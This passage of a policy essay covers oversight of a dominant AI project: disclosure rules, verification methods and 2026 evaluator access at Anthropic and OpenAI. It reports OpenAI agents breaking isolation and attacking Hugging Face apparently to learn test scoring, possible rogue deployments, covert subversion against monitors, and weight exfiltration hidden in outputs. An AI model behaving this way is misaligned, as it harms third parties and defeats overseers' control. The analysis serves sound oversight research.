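| Intelligence committees | Nothing, unless the work is an intelligence activity | Never |
| Public and rivals | A summary of the risk assessments | 1 September |

The company would have done nine months' worth of research at the old pace by the time state regulators received their summary, and eighteen months' worth by the time the public heard anything. If the company then cancelled the release, neither the public nor the Commission would get a report on this model.

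The state laws don't treat faster research as a catastrophic risk in itself. If the company concluded that a faster model was more likely to escape control, its assessment would have to cover that risk. But it might conclude that the danger was small and barely mention the speed-up. A safety employee who reasonably believed that the model posed a specific and substantial danger could go to California's attorney general immediately, but a surprising gain in productivity might not meet that standard.

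### What existing rules leave out for a single project

The revenue threshold would exclude some of the projects that outsiders most need to watch. A company that sells nothing until it has built a superintelligence, as Safe Superintelligence intends, could spend billions and still have no revenue. It wouldn't count as a large developer, so it wouldn't need to publish a framework or report on internal use. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would also cover companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Spending is a better test for a project that no longer depends on customers.

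Anthropic's proposal would close other gaps too. Developers would have to assess the risk from automated research, because faster research could make the other risks they assess worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell. But this schedule would be slow for the company in the illustration, which could do eighteen months' worth of research in the six months between reports. Anthropic acknowledges that faster progress might require more frequent reports.

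Most of the state rules would not cover a government programme. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a developer as a nongovernmental person or organisation, and Illinois does the same. California's law excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The federal government could therefore end most of the leading company's duties to report by taking it over, perhaps without intending to.

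Some features of these laws also assume several developers. California's annual report on incidents must be anonymous, but if there were only one developer, everyone would know which company it described. Officials would have to disclose the project's incidents or say very little. New York divides the cost of its regulator among the developers it regulates, so a single developer would pay all of it. The state can compel payment, which limits the company's influence, but legislators might worry that the regulator's budget depended on one company staying in New York.

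No existing rule gives foreign governments a right to be told about the speed-up, and none of the state laws requires a developer to disclose the purpose of its next training run. A better rule for a dominant project would start disclosure deadlines on the day of a discovery instead of the day of a release.

| Audience | What the project would disclose | Deadline after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
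| Regulator and resident observers | All the evidence, with training methods available to read on site | 3 days |
| Legislative committee and member states | The size of the speed-up, the model's permissions and the next planned runs | 2 weeks |
| Public | The measured speed-up, the main safeguards and the observers' opinion of both | 1 month |

These deadlines are guesses, and a fixed number would become outdated. The law could instead require each public report before the project had done as much research as it used to do in three months. For a project working three times as fast, that would be one month. But the project would have to measure its own speed, and would have a reason to understate it.

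### Leaks, complicity and misleading summaries

A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, a group of eight would have about an 8% chance of at least one leak, and a group of 40 about 33%. People don't actually leak independently, since one scandal can prompt several of them to talk. The risk is a reason to let few people see the training methods, but it doesn't justify hiding the project's capabilities from everyone. Anthropic already separates its outside evaluators into three tiers, and a dominant project could do the same with officials.

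People in the inner tiers can also become complicit. Once a legislator has heard about a programme and said nothing, the officials running it can claim that she approved. In 2009 the CIA said it had told Nancy Pelosi in 2002 about harsh interrogation methods its officers had used. She replied that the agency had told her it was not using waterboarding. The briefing was secret, so the public couldn't easily find out who was right, and Pelosi had to defend her silence as well as question the agency's conduct.

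This objection shows that a briefing shouldn't count as consent, but it doesn't justify telling legislators less. Those briefed could have a right to record a written objection, consult cleared experts and demand that the project inform the next tier. A majority of member states, or a committee of the legislature, might have the power to make the project publish a capability but not a method. The project's leaders would then have a reason to answer objections privately before anyone used that power.

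Public disclosures can also mislead, as the Smyth Report did. METR found differences between the private and public versions of Anthropic's risk report. State laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. But an outsider who sees only the redacted version will struggle to prove that an omission made it misleading.

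Anthropic sensibly proposes that someone who reads only the public report should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who has seen everything. An evaluator with access to the unredacted version would publish a review stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the report's main claims. A dominant project's evaluators would have to be free to say publicly that the public version was misleading, even if they couldn't explain exactly how. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but the warning would come from someone who hadn't written the report.

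## Ways to inspect a project without taking its secrets out

Evaluators can warn the public that a report is misleading only if they have seen what the project left out. But showing them this material creates security risks. Each observer is one more person a foreign agency could bribe or threaten. Someone could also break into her computer, and she works for an outside organisation whose staff and servers may be easier to attack than the project's own.

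Evaluators already take precautions against leaks. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise handling awkward questions. They are also warned against confirming that METR lacks access to something, since a person who asked about several models could work out which one it had. Narrow access limits how much any one employee could sell, but it can't prevent an employee from selling what she has seen.

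### Security levels for weights and for ideas

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level corresponds to the attackers a developer could probably keep out. The right-hand column is an inference about what each level would mean for an observer.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Probable consequence for an observer |
|---|---|---|
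| 1 | Amateurs | An ordinary account |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | A managed laptop and a strong login |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Vetting, narrow permissions and a log of what she opens |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | Work only on the project's machines |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated room that no device or file enters or leaves unchecked |

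Insiders become a serious concern at security level 3, and observers count as insiders. At level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes attackers with the resources of a state and expertise years ahead of anything public. If an observer took notes from such a project back to an office with level 2 security, the secrets in them would have only level 2 protection. She would have to leave her notes at the project, or her employer would need security as good as the project's, which few nonprofits could afford.

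Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect, as Aschenbrenner warned. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them and notes that for some, a glimpse of a screen can be enough.

### Two attacks on METR in 2026

METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a rented server. A bug in an app written largely by AI silently switched off the login page. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key (the password that lets a program use a model) and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for public models. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use a lot of computing and the key had no spending limit.

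In May, hackers possibly looking for access to frontier models attacked METR more systematically. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff deceptive messages. During the same period, a public tool for reading test transcripts had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data, including some answers from sensitive models that staff had put in the wrong database. METR took the tool offline when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent researcher eventually reported.

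After investigating with its security consultants, METR concluded that nobody had accessed sensitive information in either incident. The hackers had probed the faulty tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. METR's conclusion is probably right, but it depends on the logs, and METR has since extended its logging. Keeping sensitive data separate contained the damage in March, but in the May incident a filing mistake had already broken that separation, and METR was partly lucky.

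A dominant project could avoid such risks by keeping all its data on its own premises, but it would then control the observers' tools. It would be better to find checks that need less secret data.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear weapons experts have worked on this problem for decades. An inspector who wants to confirm that a container holds a warhead could measure the radiation passing through it, but the measurements would reveal the warhead's design. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurements and shows only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. Britain and Norway built two prototypes to a joint design and tried them in an exercise, with radioactive cobalt in place of bomb material.

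Information barriers are hard to trust because the host worries that the device might secretly store the measurements, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed avoiding the sensitive measurement altogether. They would use a zero-knowledge protocol, in which one side convinces the other that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

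In their example, Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She secretly puts 637 marbles in each of two buckets, then empties one bag into each. If Bob counts 677 in both buckets, he knows the bags were equal, but not that each held 40. To test whether the buckets started equal, he has her prepare ten pairs and inspects nine of them before she uses the last.

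Their later paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), applies this to warheads. The detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there are no electronics to tamper with. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe how an inspection would work:

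1. Both sides agree on the number of bubbles that each detector should show at the end, for example 1,200.
2. The host privately measures how many bubbles form behind each part of a genuine warhead.
3. The host preloads the detectors with the difference. Where 500 bubbles would form, the detector starts with 700, and where 900 would form, it starts with 300.
4. The inspector chooses at random which preloaded set goes with a trusted reference warhead and which goes with the warhead under inspection.
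5. The host exposes both warheads to neutrons, and both sides count the bubbles.

If the warheads match, every detector shows about 1,200 bubbles, plus or minus about 35 from random noise. The inspector could have predicted that, so she learns nothing about the design. A host with a fake warhead could prepare a second set of detectors to match the fake, but there is only a 50% chance that the inspector pairs that set with the fake. The host's chance of escaping detection in all five rounds is 1/2⁵, or about 3%, if the test always detects a mismatch.

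Philippe and colleagues tested the method on steel and aluminium cubes hidden under a cover. The matching arrangement produced a flat result, and three of the four altered ones were easy to detect. The fourth, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was borderline and needed more measurements. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it shows that the principle works but not that the method would catch every fake warhead.

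A panel at Sandia National Laboratories had already pointed out a deeper problem in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015). The protocol shows only that objects are the same, so they could all be empty containers unless the inspector has another reason to trust the reference warhead, such as having picked it from a deployed missile. A failed test can also leak secrets, because the bubbles no longer add up to a flat pattern and part of the preload shows through. Even a slight misalignment might reveal the design over many tests. The panel suggested mixing the detectors before anyone counts them, which would hide where the differences were.

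An AI model is easier to use as a reference than a warhead is, because digital copies can be identical. Evaluators could test a model thoroughly and later check that the project was still running the same one, though they would still have to trust their original tests.

### Reading rooms, borrowed computers and enclaves

Several kinds of check might suit an AI project, and no single method covers all the claims that outsiders might want to confirm. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists such claims, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the amount of computing power in use.

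| Method | Claim it can check | What it reveals | Known cost | Use outside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | What code, logs and documents contain | Everything the observer reads and remembers | Mostly staff time | Yes, for telecoms software |
| Secure enclave | Approved software and an approved model are running | The agreed results | Unclear for the largest models | Yes, in commercial services |
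| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model produced an answer | Almost nothing else | Up to hundreds of seconds per answer | An early commercial release |
| Recomputation | Logged answers came from the declared model | Weights and conversations, to the checking machine | Roughly 1% more computing to recheck 1% of answers | Not yet by outside inspectors |
| Power sensors | The general type of work on the chips | A rough pattern of activity | Not yet measured at scale | A test site with a hostile team |

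The simplest method is to let observers read secret material in a guarded room, on a computer that belongs to the project and has no outside connection. Illinois will let developers impose similar conditions on their auditors. These conditions make it hard to take files out, but observers can still remember the ideas they read. The project can also see which files observers open, and so guess what they suspect, unless an outside body controls the computer's logs.

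From 2010 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined its equipment and source code for the British government. In 2018 and 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff couldn't fully confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. An observer at an AI project who reads a model's instructions in a closed room would have the same difficulty confirming that the model in use runs on those instructions.

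Secure enclaves address part of this problem. An enclave is a protected area of a chip that encrypts the data it is working on, so that even the computer's owner can't easily read it. The chip also calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a key from the manufacturer. An outsider can check the signature remotely. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, explains how to extend this to a model's weights. It divides the weight file into blocks, calculates a fingerprint for each, and combines them into a single fingerprint, which it publishes. Changing any block would change the combined fingerprint, and the computer checks each block as it reads it.

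This could let an evaluator test a developer's model without receiving the weights, while keeping the test questions secret from the developer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes this arrangement. The questions might themselves be dangerous, for example if they concerned biological weapons.

But enclaves require everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer, and they give limited protection against an expert with physical access to the machine. A dominant project would have both the experts and the machines. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current enclaves also don't usually suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced that the company had contributed to research in this area to protect its weights and its users' data.

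### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptography could remove the need to trust the chip. The developer publishes a commitment to a model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that existing proof systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. It proposes checking only a random sample of the calculation, which is much faster but gives a weaker guarantee.

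Cryptographic proofs are getting faster. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* examines the launch of Attestable, a commercial proof system with a claimed speed of 53 tokens (word fragments) a second on a model with 31 billion parameters. Checking a proof took less than a second, but the launch figures did not include the time needed to create one, which matters most to a project answering millions of questions.

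Inspecting a project by recomputation takes fewer resources. The developer logs each question, each answer and the random numbers the model used to choose its words, and a separate machine repeats a sample of the work. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the repeat can produce a slightly different answer even when nobody has cheated. If the checker tolerates small differences, someone who is cheating can hide things in them.

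*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) measured how much weight data a thief who controls the machine running a model could disguise as ordinary answers. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, the paper's verification check limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the machine's output, while wrongly flagging about one item in 10,000. Stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 200 days, compared with about one day without the check.

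Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tries to remove the tolerance. He finds that software can predict and exactly reproduce the rounding, which only looks random. If this works widely, a checker could reject any difference. Extending it from answers to a project's training runs would be much harder, because every component would have to be reproducible and any software update might break that reproducibility. The checking machine also needs a copy of the weights, so it would have to be inside the project, where the project could interfere with it.

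Anthropic has gone furthest towards using such checks in practice. In spring 2026 it began work on "provable inference", a way of signing a model's output so that anyone checking it could trace it to a specific set of weights. In an October update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it reported a prototype that runs on its production systems. It also began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic now prefers the term "inference verification", because it thinks several methods could provide the assurance it wants and the old name suggested a narrower approach.

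This is an advance on laboratory trials, but all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which hasn't published the cost. The company is also checking its own systems, mainly against theft and tampering. For outsiders to rely on the results, someone independent would need to hold the fingerprint of the approved model and confirm that no answers bypassed the check. A company that wants the system for its own security might agree to this more readily than to a system designed only for inspectors.

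### Watching the chips from outside

Sensors on the power supply can show whether chips are probably training a model or answering questions, because the two kinds of work use electricity differently. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that coarse measurements like these can be an advantage between rival countries, since they reveal very little about a training method. An inspector could also own the sensors, so she would not have to trust reports from the project's computers.

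Coarse totals can miss a short extra round of training, just as chip-hour accounts can. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only aggregates, such as a model's total training computation or the share of computing spent on training, would not be enough.

The closest thing to a field trial is a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Lucid has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of AI chips in a research cluster, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and also publishes the failures. This is a better test than a demonstration with a cooperative host, but the attackers don't have a state's budget or years to prepare.

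The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that there are workable ways to verify international agreements on AI, though not for every use of it. It predicts that detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices would face severe political obstacles. It also finds negative claims particularly hard to verify. A project can prove that an approved model answered a question far more easily than it can prove that no other model is running anywhere.

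### Problems that nobody thought to declare

All these methods need a precise claim about a known object. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a device that compared the coolant leak with the legal limit would have shown that the leak was within it, and nobody would have thought to declare the clogged filters and dirty coolers that hinted at corrosion. The resident inspectors also missed what these signs meant, but they had the chance to ask about them.

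Even an accurate check of a model's weights may not show how the whole system behaves. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses Anthropic's Fable model, whose launch documents described a separate program that would detect people using Fable to develop frontier language models and make its answers to them worse without telling them. If Anthropic hadn't disclosed this, a check that covered only Fable's weights could have passed while those users received the worse answers. An engineer inside the company would have known about the program, and an observer who talked to her might have found out.

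Some conclusions also require judgement about many facts at once. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. One finding, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run autonomously without people knowing. No developer could have settled that claim by attaching a proof to a model's answers.

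Technical checks could still reduce the number of people who need sensitive access. If a machine can confirm which model is running, no observer needs to handle the weights to find out. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this lets a project safely accept more monitoring. Such checks help much less with an observer who reads research plans and sits in on meetings, because the ideas she learns that way are what the project most wants to protect.

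## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

An observer is most likely to notice unexpected problems if she can read plans and question staff. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside evaluators do both. No law required it, and each company chose its evaluators and negotiated what they could see and publish.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and many co-authors, offers a standard for judging such arrangements. It calls for auditors who are independent of the company and have deep, secure access to its unpublished information. It also defines four levels of assurance, which range from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The arrangements of 2026 are far from the highest level because the evaluators mostly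 have to trust that the company's records are genuine, so their presence inside the company may provide less assurance than it seems to.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, then investigated, and METR published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

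Apollo Research argues that testing finished models would have missed the incident, which seems right. Evaluators who receive a model shortly before release normally test it in their own set-up, without hundreds of other agents. By then, further training might have removed the behaviour or taught the model to hide it. The key evidence was in OpenAI's records of an internal test.

This is a good reason to give outsiders access during training and internal use. But resident evaluators might not have caught the attack in time either. METR and Redwood knew which test to examine and what had gone wrong in it. A resident would have had to notice one suspicious exchange among all the company's tests while it was happening.

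The investigation was also unusually open. According to Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its code or prompts. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can, which would not be true of METR's next major report.

### Anthropic's three tiers of access

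Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

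Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposal, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any limits on access.

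METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier would get less information but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards. Until then, the public could infer little from SecureBio's silence about a danger, since Anthropic might have refused permission to publish.

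Accounts of the top tier differ on how Anthropic restricts customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network). Reuters reports that all three are off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic may remove them from what METR publishes. The difference matters because an evaluator who can read about the architecture can use it to check a claim even if she can't publish it, while one who can't read about it has to trust the company on anything that depends on it.

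Legal privilege could be the widest exception. A company will probably call in its lawyers after any serious incident, and much of the frankest discussion of what went wrong may then be privileged. A law for a dominant project could limit this exception by requiring the project to give evaluators a factual account of every incident, whatever its lawyers advise.

UA.News adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This may matter as much as the laptops, because six people can't read everything that a large AI company writes. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes this criticism in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that six evaluators look inadequate by Anthropic's own comparison with bank examiners, because large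 banks have teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up and to leave some things unreviewed. He is probably right, although six people can still learn a lot if they choose well what to review. They would need to state which areas they had not examined, so that readers didn't assume they had approved them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, the research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Each has a particular focus, and thezvi quotes descriptions of the work from OpenAI and the assessors.

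METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and examine saved versions of the model, training transcripts and records from the monitors. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the monitors. Concentrating on one run lets METR study it in depth, but the findings may not apply to other runs. A company that wanted a good result could also offer a run that it already knew was free of misaligned behaviour.

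Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

It will be hard to confirm that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, because the most successful attempts would leave the fewest traces. Apollo's work on detection should help. If its staff planted examples of subversive reasoning and OpenAI's monitors caught nearly all of them, a clean record would be much more convincing than if the monitors had missed half.

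Commentators have disagreed about whether OpenAI can withhold unfavourable evidence. According to Apollo's summary of its terms, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". So OpenAI can ask to remove unfavourable evidence that is also confidential. Nearly everything inside an AI company is confidential, so the rule protects Apollo's conclusions better than it protects the evidence for them. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

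Under another clause, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend to meet a deadline. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it can publish it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

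The clause has a legitimate purpose, since employees can misremember or hold grudges. But it gives the company the most control over accounts of things nobody recorded, which are the evidence resident observers are most useful for gathering. A fairer rule for a dominant project would let observers publish an unconfirmed account, labelled as such, alongside the project's reply.

| Evaluator | What it can see | Who decides on publication |
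|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow question | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More internal information | The evaluator, but Anthropic can redact |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment staff can see | The evaluator, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories |
| OpenAI (Apollo) | Selected models, saved versions, training data and monitoring records | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions and must attest to some staff accounts |

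In September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the November terms fall short of that promise because they don't provide employee-level access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the terms unacceptable. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. It calls the agreements a first phase, so the terms may improve, but nothing obliges the company to offer better ones.

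### Payment and the choice of evaluators

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for risk assessments. In August, it announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months, so it could lose a developer's goodwill and still fund its work. Developers do give it free tokens and free access to models, but it is still in a much better position than the factory auditors in Gujarat, who depended on their clients for fees. Like those auditors, though, it can be replaced by someone more lenient. Reuters reports that experts worry about this because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews.

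Anthropic's published criteria say that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part, but its operational independence is less clear. Without access to unreleased models, METR wouldn't go bankrupt, though it would lose much of what makes its work distinctive.

Anthropic has also chosen Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and assess whether they behave as intended. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to sell services based on Claude, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, so it may satisfy Anthropic's criterion. However, a damaging report about Claude would make Accenture's Claude-based services harder to sell. A stricter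 rule would exclude any evaluator that sells the developer's products, just as Illinois will bar auditors with a financial interest in a developer.

Goodfire's work for OpenAI raises the separate question of whom the evaluation serves. OpenAI says the primary audience is its own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company with a prospective buyer has a reason to please that buyer, and a dominant project could afford to make such offers to every capable evaluator. The project's members could forbid it to buy any organisation that evaluates it.

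### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

Before its embedded work began, METR started a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October under wider redaction rules, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the staffing as the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which adds up to a little more than half a year of one person's work.

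METR's team reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI usage, and held about 15 interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more access than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to use the unreleased models. Its findings therefore depend on scores that Anthropic supplied, and they would have been more reliable if a second team had repeated a sample of the tests.

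Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this judgement partly on benchmarks and partly on evidence that METR could not publish. The table gives the main estimates.

| What METR measured or judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall rate of improvement | About 2 times the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
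| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Productivity that staff reported with the best internal model | About 12 times |

The benchmark index combines many tests into one score. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, it is rising 1.9 times as fast. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects the uncertainty. A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was.

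METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The analysis of Anthropic's models alone may have understated their earlier progress, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an error. Alternatively, those models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, in which case the acceleration may be real and the comparison misleading. An observer at a dominant project would have no comparable developers to include, so she might never find out that her estimate was sensitive to which developers it covered.

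The staff's own figure came from informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code twelve times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many of her extra experiments will fail. The polls are more useful as a warning about interviews, because employees can sincerely describe their productivity and still give outsiders an exaggerated idea of the company's progress.

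METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed, so even perfect access wouldn't have given METR a definite answer.

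The inside information that mattered most was about models the company had never released. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thinks the internal models rule that argument out. METR placed them on the same timeline as public models by dating each one to when most Anthropic employees gained access to it. METR thought they made a lasting change in the trend more plausible, but not certain.

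METR said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that it saw no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would slow progress within the next twelve months. It considered algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data. It warned that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might be missing some bottlenecks. The conclusion about bottlenecks is probably the one governments most need to check, since it concerns how much time they have to prepare. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so readers cannot see most of METR's reasons.

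METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem. Outsiders could trust a competent evaluator to report clear evidence, but where experts could reasonably disagree, outsiders need to see the evidence to judge whether METR chose the best interpretation. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own staff disagreed about some points.

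Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its earlier study of possible rogue deployments at four AI companies. METR said that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Evaluators can often discuss rogue deployments without explaining how a company trains its models, but they can hardly avoid training methods when studying why research has sped up. A dominant project might therefore be open about many risks and still hide the evidence on how fast it was advancing.

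### Differences between the public and private risk reports

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI assistance had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its speed, a claim that Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup there was just below a factor of 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

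METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Overall, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because readers couldn't tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be above 2. The difference mattered because METR thought the company's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. After reading METR's November findings, Cotra also thought that Anthropic had crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

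The factor of 2 in the risk report and METR's headline estimate measure different things. The company compared its research with AI assistance to the same research without it, while METR compared the recent improvement in models with that of an earlier period. Because both figures were close to 2, a reader could mistake one for confirmation of the other.

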